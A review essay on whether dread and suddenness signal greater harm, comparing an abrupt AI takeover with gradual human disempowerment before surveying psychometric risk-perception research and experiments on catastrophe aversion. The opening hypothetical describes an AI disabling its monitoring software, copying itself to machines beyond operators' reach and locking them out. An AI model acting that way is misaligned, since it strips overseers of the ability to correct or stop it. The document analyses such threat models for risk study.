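# Do dread and suddenness signal greater harm? Irreversibility and the chance to correct course in abrupt and gradual catastrophes

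## The question and the terms it needs

In risk research, dread is the set of reactions people have to hazards they see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and hard to reduce. Epidemics, nuclear accidents and plane crashes tend to provoke it. *The Risks We Dread* reports that traffic crashes, household accidents and medical errors mostly do not, even though they are frequent and deadly. Psychologists, biologists and risk analysts disagree about whether hazards that provoke more dread are also more harmful. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence, because people who study how AI could cause a catastrophe describe both a fast route and a slow one.

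Suppose a company connects a highly capable AI system to power grids, cloud computing and freight, and the system pursues a goal its developers did not intend. One weekend it disables the software that monitors it, copies itself to machines its operators cannot reach, and locks them out of the networks they would need to respond. By the following Friday, governments have permanently lost the ability to act against it. This is an abrupt takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans within a short time.

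Now suppose that no system ever rebels. Firms hand over hiring, investment and purchasing to AI because their competitors have done so. Governments come to rely on taxes on AI profits and have less reason to heed citizens whose work they no longer need. AI systems produce most of the news, entertainment and policy advice. People still vote, and many of them live comfortably. After forty years they can no longer change anything that matters, and no remaining institution could restore their ability to do so. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of process, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them.

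By stipulation, both stories end with the same number of people alive, equally comfortable, and permanently without influence over the future. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set out both routes as chains of steps. In the acute chain, harmful effects spread on a large scale, intervention fails, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, and recovery fails. In the slow chain, authority passes to AI systems, human agency erodes, and the realistic means of restoring it disappear, all without a catastrophe. They count disempowerment as permanent only once those means are gone, so delegating authority while keeping working ways to take it back does not qualify.

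Most people would probably find the takeover more frightening. *On the dynamics emerging from pandemics and infodemics* notes, in reviewing earlier studies, that people are more averse to events that harm or kill many in a short time than to events with similar consequences over a longer one. Those studies concern hazards such as terrorism and disease, so applying the result to AI is an extrapolation.

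### Three positions

The evidence bears on three claims:

1. The features that provoke dread are markers of greater harm, so the stronger reaction is roughly right.

2. The stronger reaction is a bias, and people would do better to correct for it.

3. A gradual loss can be just as final as an abrupt one, and only seems easier to correct.

The case that dread and suddenness signal greater harm starts from a comparison of equal death tolls. Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, compare an event that kills 100 people at once with one that kills 10 people a year for ten years. The first is a dread risk, a rare event that kills many people at once. The second is a continuous risk, a frequent hazard that kills a few people at a time over a long period. In their simulations, the dread risk causes the larger cumulative loss of population,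 and they call people's greater fear of it "ecologically rational", meaning that it suits the environment people live in. McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025), in *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’*, reach a related conclusion from evolutionary theory. In their model, natural selection favours more caution about aggregate risks, which strike many people together, than about independent risks, which strike people one by one.

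A version of the marker claim has also been made about AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) focuses on power-seeking systems on the grounds that a system that actively resists correction is harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably. This is a plausible premise for choosing what to study, but it is not a measured result.

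On the bias side, *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* argues that people overreact when a possible loss triggers strong emotion, even if the loss is extremely unlikely. Once they have the risk in mind, the amount they will pay to avoid it often barely depends on its probability. The standard illustration is that many Americans drove instead of flying in the months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused 1,595 additional road deaths. McNamara and colleagues cite his figure and agree with him that preferring to drive is not rational in the present environment. Their theory explains where the fear might have come from but does not justify it, so it supports the marker claim less than it first seems to.

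The claim about gradual loss is that people fear slow decline too little, whether or not they fear plane crashes too much. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until a modest trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. She compares the accumulative kind to a boiling frog. Her version still ends with a crash, whereas that of Kulveit and colleagues need not. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the people who would notice, organise and push back. If he is right, a slow catastrophe gives people a real chance to correct course, and an abrupt takeover deserves the greater fear.

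### What "sudden" runs together

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "sudden". *The Sendai Framework Terminology* (2017), from the United Nations' disaster-risk office (UNDRR), defines a sudden-onset disaster by a triggering event that "emerges quickly or unexpectedly", but a hazard can have either property without the other. The glossary also gives epidemic disease as an example of slow onset, while Bodemer and colleagues give a pandemic as an example of a dread risk. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a pandemic takes months to grow from a handful of cases, which is slow compared with an earthquake and very fast compared with heart disease.

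The question requires distinguishing between the speed of the harm, the warning time, the chance of stopping the harm beforehand, and the chance of undoing it afterwards.

From here on, suddenness means only how quickly a harm goes from its first visible sign to its full size. A water pipe that freezes and bursts can flood a kitchen in minutes. That flood is sudden even if the weather forecast predicted the frost three days earlier, leaving ample time to prevent it by turning off the water.

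Warning time is the time between the first recognisable sign of a harm and the last moment at which anyone can stop it. It can be close to nothing even when the harm takes decades. Builders used asbestos widely before anyone realised that it damaged health. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) calls such hazards latent risks, in which many people cause damage without knowing it. A builder who breathed the fibres in his twenties might feel the first symptom in his sixties, when giving up the work could no longer help him. Drought poses a milder form of the same problem because it develops slowly, sometimes over years, and its onset is generally hard to detect, according to the CIMA Foundation's disaster glossary. The common assumption that slow-onset disasters leave more time to plan an evacuation, found in the Platform on Disaster Displacement's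 *Key definitions*, therefore holds only where somebody recognises the onset.

Warning time ends at the point of no return, the moment after which available actions can no longer prevent the outcome. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, argues that for AI this moment may come years before any visible takeover. In one of his examples, a dangerous system is still contained, but nobody knows how to make such systems safe and rival developers are about to build and release their own. Conquest might take years, and nothing anyone did in those years would change the result. If so, we can infer little about the warning time in the gradual story above from its forty years. The warning time in the abrupt story could also be longer than its single weekend, since the warning signs could have begun long before.

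A long warning time does not guarantee a good chance of preventing the harm. The owners of a block of flats with a leaking roof may all see the damp patch, and a roofer could mend the roof in a week, but they may argue about who should pay until the ceiling comes down eight years later. By contrast, a cook whose pan of oil catches fire has perhaps half a minute to act, but promptly covering the pan with a lid will usually put the fire out.

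The chance of undoing a harm is also a separate matter. Someone who deletes a year of photographs with one wrong click loses them suddenly and without warning, but may restore them all from a backup that evening. Tooth enamel wears away over decades and does not grow back, though a dentist can cover the damage. A harm is irreversible when people cannot undo it even with every resource they have. Discussions of AI often set a lower bar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert assessment, refers to loss of control where regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that wording and bases its whole scheme of responses on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". That difference matters here too, because people still have some chance of correcting course when recovery is extremely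 costly but not impossible.

AI researchers have begun to separate some of these factors. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) lists the speed of a loss of control, which could be instantaneous or take years, separately from whether the loss is active or passive. In an active loss, AI systems work to undermine human control, while in a passive loss, people stop exercising meaningful oversight. In principle, a passive loss could be quick and an active one slow.

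### Expected harm and the chance of correction

Kasirzadeh distinguishes four meanings of "risk": an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequence. The fourth is the useful one for comparing hazards. In her medical example, an AI system gives wrong advice in 1% of consultations and a wrong answer costs $500,000 on average, so the risk is $5,000 per consultation.

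That sum leaves out anyone who might catch the mistake. Put a pharmacist behind the system who spots four wrong prescriptions in five before the patient takes them, and the figure drops to $1,000. The general formula is

expected harm = p × L × (1 − q)

where p is the probability that the harm gets under way, L is the loss if nothing corrects it, and q is the chance of correction. Correction means stopping a harm before it is complete or undoing it afterwards. L has to include the timing of the loss as well as its final size. In the two AI stories the final states are equal, but the abrupt takeover also deprives people of the forty years in which the gradual course still leaves them some influence. The formula treats correction as all or nothing, which is a simplification: a family that repairs its flooded kitchen has still lost the use of it for a month.

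Three things have to happen for a correction to succeed. Someone must notice the harm in time, the people with the power to act must agree on action in time, and the action must work. So

q = (noticed in time) × (action agreed in time) × (action works)

with each term conditional on the ones before it. Management writers have a similar sequence for foreseeable business disasters: Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman, as West, in *Best In Brief*, summarises them, speak of recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation.

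Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also multiply three probabilities, the chances that a hazard gets past prevention, response and resilience. In their product, one strong layer of defence can hold back a hazard that defeats the other two. A correction needs all three of its steps to succeed, so one weak step makes it unlikely. If each step has a 90% chance, q is about 73%. If the chance of agreement alone falls to 20%, q falls to about 16% and the expected harm roughly triples. Better detection, such as another photograph of the damp patch under the leaking roof, would then help very little.

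Stopping a harm and undoing it are two separate opportunities, and each needs all three steps. If s is the chance of stopping the harm beforehand and u is the chance of undoing it if that fails, then q = s + (1 − s) × u. When s and u are both 50%, q is 75%. If the harm is irreversible, u is zero and q drops to 50%, so the expected harm doubles even though the harm is no more probable and no larger.

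Abrupt and gradual AI catastrophes are hard to correct at different steps. In an abrupt takeover, everybody notices eventually, but people may not agree on a response within days, and the response may not work against a system that resists it. In a gradual disempowerment, an early response might work well, but people may not notice the problem or agree to act in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that subtle decreases in human control might go undetected until people have already ceded their authority. Agreement may be even harder than detection, because Kulveit and colleagues expect the companies that gain from replacing people to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. The two cases could therefore have the same low q for different reasons.

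### What would count as tracking

A feature of a hazard tracks harm if hazards that have it also tend to have a lower q, a larger L or a higher p, and if the other two terms do not cancel the difference. The second condition matters because dread risks are rare by definition, so a larger loss per event may come with a smaller probability, and harm depends on the product. Stronger feelings about a hazard are not, on their own, evidence of tracking. If people's alarm rises when an experimenter changes only the pace of a harm and holds p, L and q fixed, that is evidence of bias. But if faster hazards leave people less time to agree on a response, part of the alarm is justified.

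Dread features also tend to occur together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them. Hazards that strike fast are often large, poorly understood and outside the control of the people they hit. If fast hazards have a low q only because they usually give little warning, then a slow hazard with an equally short warning time has the same low q without causing the alarm that speed does.

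## Surveys: which features make people dread a hazard

The evidence that frightening features occur together comes from surveys. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, with two colleagues, published a study of why people accept some dangerous activities and object to others that kill fewer people. They asked volunteers to score a list of hazards on several numerical scales, then looked for patterns in the scores. Researchers call this approach the psychometric paradigm, and most later work on dread either uses it or criticizes it.

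### From ratings to factors

The 76 participants came from the League of Women Voters in Oregon and judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) describe the procedure in *What makes risk acceptable*, which repeated the study with almost the same instructions. Some participants ordered the 30 items by the risk of dying from them and gave the least risky a score of 10, so an item that seemed twice as risky scored 20. Others scored the items for their benefit to society. Everybody then rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine other scales, such as how new the risk is and how soon death follows.

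Each hazard has an average rating on each of nine scales, and some of these ratings rise and fall together from hazard to hazard. In the repeat study, nuclear power averaged 6.0 for catastrophic potential and 5.3 for dread, commercial aviation 6.0 and 4.5, and bicycles 2.3 and 1.6. Factor analysis replaces a group of overlapping scales with one underlying dimension, called a factor. Each scale gets a loading, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely the scale follows the factor. The researchers then choose a name that fits the scales with the largest loadings, so the name is an interpretation, which matters for a dispute described below.

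Two factors accounted for about 80% of the variation in 1978 and 84% in the repeat study. Most researchers now call them dread risk and unknown risk. The table gives the loadings that Fox-Glassman and Weber report for the original study and for their own 2013 survey. A negative loading links the factor to the low end of the scale, so −0.88 for control means that people see hazards high on dread as uncontrollable.

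| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Dread factor, 1978 | Dread factor, 2013 | Unknown factor, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Death immediate to delayed | −0.45 | −0.18 | 0.83 |
| Known to unknown, for those exposed | −0.39 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Known to unknown, for science | −0.28 | −0.10 | 0.85 |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | −0.24 | −0.88 | −0.34 |
| New to old | 0.14 | −0.31 | −0.88 |
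| Kills one at a time to kills many at once | 0.55 | 0.85 | −0.18 |
| People are calm about it to people dread it | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| Certain not to be fatal to certain to be fatal | 0.91 | 0.67 | −0.70 |

Slovic's group soon ran a larger survey, in which 175 people rated 90 hazards on 18 characteristics, and more characteristics were grouped under each factor. In the usual summary, from *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987), the dread factor covers hazards that people judge uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary, hard to reduce and dangerous to future generations. The unknown factor covers hazards whose harm is unobservable, new, delayed and poorly understood.

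### Correction, delay and the dread factor

Two of the dread items, "uncontrollable" and "hard to reduce", seem to concern the chance to correct course. The control scale measures this only loosely, because participants in the repeat study judged whether someone exposed to the hazard could avoid death or serious injury "by personal skill or diligence". Commercial aviation scored 2.7 and motorcycles 4.9. A passenger can do nothing about a failing engine, but the pilot, the maintenance crew and air traffic control can do a great deal. The chance of correction depends on what anyone with the power to act could do, so a hazard can feel uncontrollable to the people exposed to it and still be easy to correct.

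Delay loads 0.83 on the unknown factor and −0.18 on dread, so a high dread score does not mean that a hazard is sudden. The delay scale does not measure suddenness either, because participants judged how long after exposure a person dies. Smoking scores as a delayed hazard because each smoker dies late, whatever the course of the tobacco epidemic. The scale closest to suddenness runs from killing people one at a time to killing many at once, but it mixes the number of deaths with their timing. A process that harmed a whole population over forty years would not fit clearly anywhere on it. None of the nine scales covers warning time.

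Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, tried to separate the features. They ran a regression on average ratings for 84 of the hazards in the larger survey to estimate how dread changes with one characteristic while the others in the model stay fixed. Danger to future generations had the strongest link with dread. A hazard one standard deviation higher on that scale was 0.57 standard deviations higher on dread.

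The timing result is much less clear. Gregory and Mendelsohn write that more immediate effects raise dread, but their printed scale runs from immediate to delayed and the coefficient is positive, which would mean that delayed effects raise it. When they regrouped the ratings into three levels, the timing coefficient fell from about 0.37 to 0.10 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The coefficient for effects on future generations also shrank, to 0.24, but was still distinguishable from zero. On this evidence, people dread harm to future generations, but it is unclear whether they dread fast harm more than slow harm.

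### The same survey almost forty years later

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded eight who had clearly not read the instructions. The remaining 75 came from across the United States and were probably a more mixed group than the League's members. Many of the hazards had also become less deadly since 1978. Even so, the order of perceived risk had hardly changed. Its rank correlation with the 1978 order was 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. Handguns, nuclear power and smoking ranked near the top, and food colouring and vaccinations near the bottom.

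The dread factor's share of the variation among the nine scales rose from 21% to 37%, and it came to include control and voluntariness, which had hardly belonged to it in 1978. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that round-the-clock news may have increased the influence of dread, though they caution that both samples are too small for a numerical comparison. They also point out that Slovic's group had already found in the 1980s that control and involuntariness belonged to the dread factor. The shift may therefore reflect peculiarities of the first study more than a change in public feeling.

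In their regression, more controllable hazards were unexpectedly judged riskier when the other eight scales were held fixed. Each step on the seven-point control scale added 14.7 points, a large effect given that the riskiest item scored only 77. Handguns and smoking help to explain this, since people rate both as fairly controllable and very dangerous. The coefficient is hard to interpret because there are only 30 hazards and the nine scales overlap heavily (control and voluntariness correlate at −0.80). The hazards people dread are typically uncontrollable, but these data do not show that uncontrollability makes a hazard seem riskier.

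### Dread and the number of deaths

Dread would track harm most simply if it rose with the number of people a hazard kills. *Rating the Risks*, an early paper on the same 30 items, compared deaths with the risk perceived by League members, students, Active Club members, and a group of experts. For the 25 items with technical estimates of annual deaths, the experts' average judgements followed the estimates so closely that the experts seemed to take "risk" to mean annual deaths. The lay groups' average judgements followed the estimates only moderately. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, while the experts judged it much less risky.

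Ignorance of death tolls explains only part of this. People do misjudge the tolls in a predictable direction. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, describe participants who thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, when diseases killed some 15 times as many. But they also report that lay estimates of annual deaths resemble the technical ones, and that lay judgements of risk do not closely follow even the lay estimates.

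Those findings concern perceived risk. Gregory and Mendelsohn looked at dread separately and concluded that participants' own estimates of expected deaths do not explain it at all. That conclusion may be too strong, because their check using coarser three-level ratings found a modest link with dread (0.23). Expected deaths still predicted perceived risk much better than they predicted dread.

Dread is only weakly linked to deaths in an average year, but that does not prove it mistaken, because people may be thinking of a very bad year. *Rating the Risks* reports that when participants were asked how many people would die if next year were disastrous, almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official American study of reactor safety had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million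 to one against it in any year. The figures are not quite comparable, because "prompt" excludes people who die later from the radiation. Still, much of the disagreement was about how many people a disaster would kill, which past annual deaths cannot settle for a technology whose worst accident has not yet happened. The surveys show that dread goes with a belief in a large worst case, but not whether that belief is correct.

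Expert judgments are also a less reliable standard than they seem. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, objects that the experts in the early work were a handful of risk-assessment professionals who claimed to know about widely different hazards. He reports that in Swedish studies of specialists, experts in nuclear technology rated the risk of nuclear power far lower than the public did but agreed with the public about radon, a natural radioactive gas. Food experts likewise rated some food risks lower than the public did but agreed with the public about risks outside their responsibility. Better knowledge of their own field or a professional stake in it could explain this pattern.

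### Emotion or judged severity

Lennart Sjöberg thinks the dread factor mostly reflects how bad people expect a hazard's consequences to be, although much of the literature treats it as a measure of emotion. Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, argues that researchers never measured dread properly and that repeating a flawed method does not make it valid. When he measured fear with a questionnaire that yielded five separate fear factors, it was only weakly related to perceived risk (Sjöberg 2000, *Specifying Factors in Radiation Risk Perception*). He also suspects that the usual account reverses cause and effect, and that people dread a hazard because they have already judged it risky. The correlations in the surveys are consistent with either direction.

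The 1978 loadings support him, because fatality had the highest loading on the second factor (0.91) and the gut-reaction item had only 0.60. But in 2013, fatality loaded at 0.67 and the gut-reaction item at 0.90. A better test is to vary the emotional tone of the questions and see which answers change.

*Judging dread* (Griffiths, 2015), a doctoral thesis, tested how emotional wording affects judgements of hazards such as smoking, uranium mining and nuclear reactor accidents. Its 1,838 participants, from 28 countries, answered the same questions in either neutral or emotionally negative language. The emotional wording had little effect on judgements of severity. It did change answers about personal control and voluntary choice, which formed a separate factor. Griffiths concludes that the dread factor is primarily an unemotional measure of severe consequences.

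However, when Griffiths had people read a short passage that either played up or played down a hazard's harm, then simply asked how serious its consequences were, the passages did shift their answers. Emotional language seems to change judgements of severity when the question is vague but have little effect when it is specific.

*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) also finds a split between severity and control in Americans' ratings of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences stayed together on one factor in all four cases, while lack of control and involuntary exposure split off into a third factor in two of them. This makes dread harder to read as a sign that a harm is difficult to correct, because the items closest to correction do not reliably belong to the dread factor and were the most affected by wording in Griffiths's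 data.

### What averaging hides

Almost all the figures above are based on ratings averaged over participants, which makes people look more alike than they are. Suppose that real differences between hazards contribute one unit of variance to risk ratings and that individual raters' quirks contribute four. A characteristic that captured the hazard differences perfectly would explain 20% of the variance in individual ratings. If 75 raters scored each hazard and the analyst averaged their scores, the variance from quirks would shrink to 4/75, or about 0.05. The same characteristic would then explain 95% of the variance in the averages, but still only 20% of the variance in individual ratings.

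In real data too, the explained share is higher for averages. Sjöberg puts it at 60% or more, against about 20% for individuals. Marris, Langford and colleagues (1997), in *Exploring the “Psychometric Paradigm”*, gave a similar questionnaire to 131 residents of Norwich, England, and analysed the answers both individually and as averages. Respondents disagreed about how risky a hazard was and about its characteristics, and some of the strong correlations between characteristics disappeared in the individual analysis. Most of the links between characteristics and perceived risk still held for individuals.

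Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) point out in *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* that most researchers who stopped averaging ratings across people also changed the question, from why hazards differ to why people differ. In data from Santiago, Chile, each change lowered the share of variation the paradigm explained by a similar amount, so part of its apparent weakness may come from asking it to explain something it was not built for. It does best at predicting which hazards a population will dread, and much less well at explaining one person's fear. Perceptions of control are also unlikely to be shared, because Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants agreed less about control than about any of the other eight characteristics.

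### Surveys about AI

Surveys about AI mostly ask how likely and how harmful people think various outcomes are. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts, all recent authors at leading machine-learning conferences, about 18 risk scenarios. These covered economic, ethical, misuse, accident, geopolitical, environmental and existential risks. Voters rated the risks as both more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and the two groups differed more on damage than on likelihood. Voters were particularly worried about misuse, such as terrorists with AI weapons. The researchers emailed 8,000 experts to recruit these 120, so the expert answers may not represent the field.

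Both groups judged existential outcomes, such as the collapse of civilisation, to be less likely than economic or ethical harms but much worse. Ratings on scales like these cannot be multiplied to give an expected harm, so we cannot tell from the answers which risk either group thinks is greater overall. Voters were keener than experts to slow AI development, as one would expect from Slovic and colleagues' earlier finding that people want stricter regulation for hazards that score higher on dread.

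Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, applied the psychometric approach to AI. They wrote 71 short scenarios about what AI might do or cause, and 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts each rated 15 of them for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public, and thought the scenarios more likely to come true. In the American survey, by contrast, experts thought the risks less likely than voters did. The results are compatible because the 71 scenarios include welcome developments such as "AI creates many jobs" as well as threats. Experts and the public disagreed widely about AI deciding legal cases and making political decisions, two ways people could hand authority to AI.

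Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave open whether the gap reflects complacency among experts or alarm among voters. Sjöberg's Swedish results are relevant because specialists tend to rate hazards in their own field lower than the public does, and AI researchers are rating hazards in theirs. This tendency does not show which group is closer to the truth.

Neither team set out to compare a sudden AI takeover with a slow loss of control. Gruetzemacher and colleagues classify their scenarios by the kind of harm and explicitly do not distinguish short-term from longer-term risks. Brauner and colleagues chose scenarios that cover different parts of society, including the economy, law, politics and education. Statements such as "AI considers humans as a threat" do not specify how quickly the situation would develop.

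An abrupt AI takeover has most of the features that went with dread in the older surveys. Gradual disempowerment threatens future generations too, but people would take many of its steps voluntarily and gain comfort and income along the way. Gregory and Mendelsohn found that people dread a hazard less when it gives them pleasure or economic gain. If that holds for AI, gradual disempowerment would arouse less dread than a takeover, even among people who understood that both end in the same permanent loss.

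## Experiments: what changes when only the timing changes

Survey researchers study existing hazards, whose frightening features often occur together, but experimenters can change one feature and hold the others fixed. Several teams have done this with the size of a death toll, the grouping of a fixed number of deaths, or the date of a forecast. Hardly anyone has varied only the speed of a harm, so most of the evidence on suddenness comes from experiments on closely related features.

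### Ten times the deaths, the same fear

*The Risks We Dread* reports nine experiments by the psychologists Mirta Galesic and Rocio Garcia-Retamero on how fear grows with the number of people a hazard kills. In the first four, participants imagined a deadly disease, a factory accident or an earthquake in their own town. One group read that it would kill 10 people within a week, another group 100, and another 1,000. Everyone then rated their fear from 0 to 10.

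Among 83 Spanish students who read about the disease, fear was 1.4 points higher for 100 deaths than for 10, a difference of 0.64 standard deviations. For 1,000 deaths it was no higher than for 100. The next three experiments, with only 44, 30 and 30 participants, had the same result, as did two later ones in Spain and Germany.

Galesic and Garcia-Retamero ruled out two simple explanations. Participants could distinguish 100 from 1,000, since they rated 1,000 as a clearly larger number and expected to be more upset about losing €1,000 than €100. The scale's upper limit did not explain the result either, since no group's average fear exceeded 8. When the researchers asked 178 Americans how many deaths it would take to make them very afraid, the median answer was 100.

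Their explanation is that 100 is roughly the size of a person's social circle, and that losing everyone they knew would have gravely threatened our ancestors' survival. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the plateau. Participants with small circles tended to name a lower toll, but the correlation across individuals between circle size and the most feared toll was only 0.11. In the last experiment, 90 students in Germany imagined a disease that would kill people somewhere in the country. Fear again rose between 10 and 100 deaths and then levelled off, even though 100 deaths scattered among some 80 million people would almost never include all of one student's friends and family.

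If dread measured the scale of a harm, 1,000 deaths should frighten people more than 100, but dread plateaued. The plateau is also hard to reconcile with the idea that dread reflects how final a loss is. A thousand deaths would wipe out a village of 1,000 and leave a city of a million almost intact, but the size of participants' towns made no reliable difference to their answers. However, the groups were so small that the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

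All the disease scenarios ran over the same week, so these experiments do not test speed. They vary L, the size of the loss in the formula for expected harm, and fear rose with L only up to about 100 deaths. No scenario went above 1,000 deaths, so fear may rise again when a whole country or the whole species is at stake.

### One large accident or many small ones

To test whether people mind deaths more when the deaths happen together, a researcher has to keep the expected number of deaths the same and change only how they are grouped. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling gave an example. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available planes is defective, but nobody knows which. If each takes a different plane, one of them will die. If they fly together, there is a three-in-four chance that they all live and a one-in-four chance that they all die. The expected number of deaths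 is one either way. Schelling thought the family should fly together, because that almost removes the chance that any of them will be left to grieve.

The US President and Vice President, however, travel separately. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, introduce their research review with both examples. They call a preference for spreading deaths out "catastrophe aversion" and the opposite preference "catastrophe acceptance". The examples differ because a surviving Vice President can take over the government. If both leaders die at once, the government also loses that means of recovery, so the grouping of deaths affects the chance of correcting course.

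In the studies that Rheinberger and Treich review, participants imagine being in charge of public safety and choose between options that affect other people's lives. Of the 19 sets of results they list, 13 point to catastrophe acceptance, three point to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed. For example, in 1984 Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, whose surveys had linked dread to catastrophic potential, asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents.

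The most detailed work comes from British transport. After a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground wanted to know whether to spend more to prevent a death in a large accident than a death in a small one. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) describes the resulting study, in which 222 members of the public discussed the issue in small groups and then answered individually. 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% disagreed.

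The participants then chose between two safety schemes with the same cost. Each would prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years, one by preventing large accidents and the other by preventing small ones. Of the participants, 46% preferred the small-accident scheme, 23% preferred the large-accident scheme, and 31% thought the two equally good. To measure how strong these preferences were, the researchers asked how much the number of deaths prevented by one scheme would have to change before the two seemed equally good. If preventing ten deaths in small accidents seemed as good as preventing twenty in large ones, for example, a death in a large accident counted for half as much as one in a small accident.

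On average, a death in a large accident counted 0.98 times as much as a death in a small one. The researchers later decided against using a plain average. If one person values large-accident deaths at twice the rate of small-accident deaths and another at half the rate, their views should cancel out, but the average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25. With a method that avoids this problem, the figure fell to 0.79.

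Participants may still have thought a large accident worse than a small one. In discussion, many doubted that spending to prevent large accidents would work, because the causes are so unusual and hard to predict. The question fixed the number of deaths each scheme would prevent, but participants apparently made their own estimate of the chance that the problem could be corrected. Someone may dread a tunnel fire more than a fall from a platform and still think a platform barrier is the better use of money.

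Two larger surveys in 2006, one of 1,033 people interviewed at home and the other of 1,957 people online, found that respondents placed slightly more value on preventing deaths in large accidents. They valued preventing a death in a major collision caused by signal failure 1.18 times as highly as preventing the death of a single passenger in a train accident, and for a fire in a tunnel the ratio was 1.11. Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010), in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, report that the difference was not statistically significant. They found much larger differences depending on whether the victims had behaved irresponsibly.

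British Rail had meanwhile assumed that the public wanted a large premium. In 1994 it began to value each death prevented at £2 million, or 2.8 times the figure for roads, in cases where an accident could affect many people who had little or no control. It based the multiplier on the judgement of experienced safety managers and other experts. The rail industry's safety board abandoned the higher value in 2003, partly because the public surveys did not support it. Even a crash near Paddington that killed 31 people in 1999 had little effect on opinion. In one study before the crash, 20% of participants thought the possibility of large accidents was a good reason to favour rail safety over road safety. In a similar study after it, 23% did.

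Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, did find that people valued safety on the Underground more highly than safety on the roads. They attributed the whole premium to control, voluntariness and responsibility, and none of it to large accidents. But the revised method of averaging cut this premium as well, from 51% to 16%, and Jones-Lee and Spackman treat 16% as effectively no difference. They add that people dread a rail accident much more than a road accident, yet will pay hardly any more to avoid it. One possible reason is that rail accidents are much rarer, and people take that into account when spending money.

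Some studies find the opposite. *Equity and Public Risk* reports that most participants would accept the certain death of one unidentified person in a group rather than expose everyone to a small independent risk with the same expected toll. In the version that Rheinberger and Treich describe, 100 of 118 people approved of sacrificing one life in a group of 100, but when other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 preferred to let everyone take the risk. Twenty-two senior French officials responsible for local safety showed strong catastrophe aversion, as did participants in a study of nuclear power. In a similar study of road accidents, participants gave less weight to each extra death, so they treated an accident that killed 100 people as about 48 times as bad as one that killed a single person. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that dread and a lack of control may explain the contrast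 between nuclear power and roads.

The wording of a question can reverse which option most people choose. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of people when the question described the outcomes as lives saved, but 78% chose the gamble when it described them as deaths. People who choose the gamble may be hoping that nobody dies, or may dislike condemning 400 people to certain death. Neither motive requires thinking that 600 deaths at once are less bad than 600 deaths spread over time. The Underground question is better evidence on that point because it offered no gamble.

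Most of these studies also involve fewer than 1,000 deaths, a tiny share of any national population, so the survivors can replace what the victims contributed to society. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Rheinberger and Treich quote, argues that losing 200 million Americans would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200. Preferences about Underground accidents are not evidence against his claim, but they do show that most people, when they have time to compare equal tolls, do not ask the authorities to spend more to prevent deaths that happen together.

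### Equal risks in a simulated world

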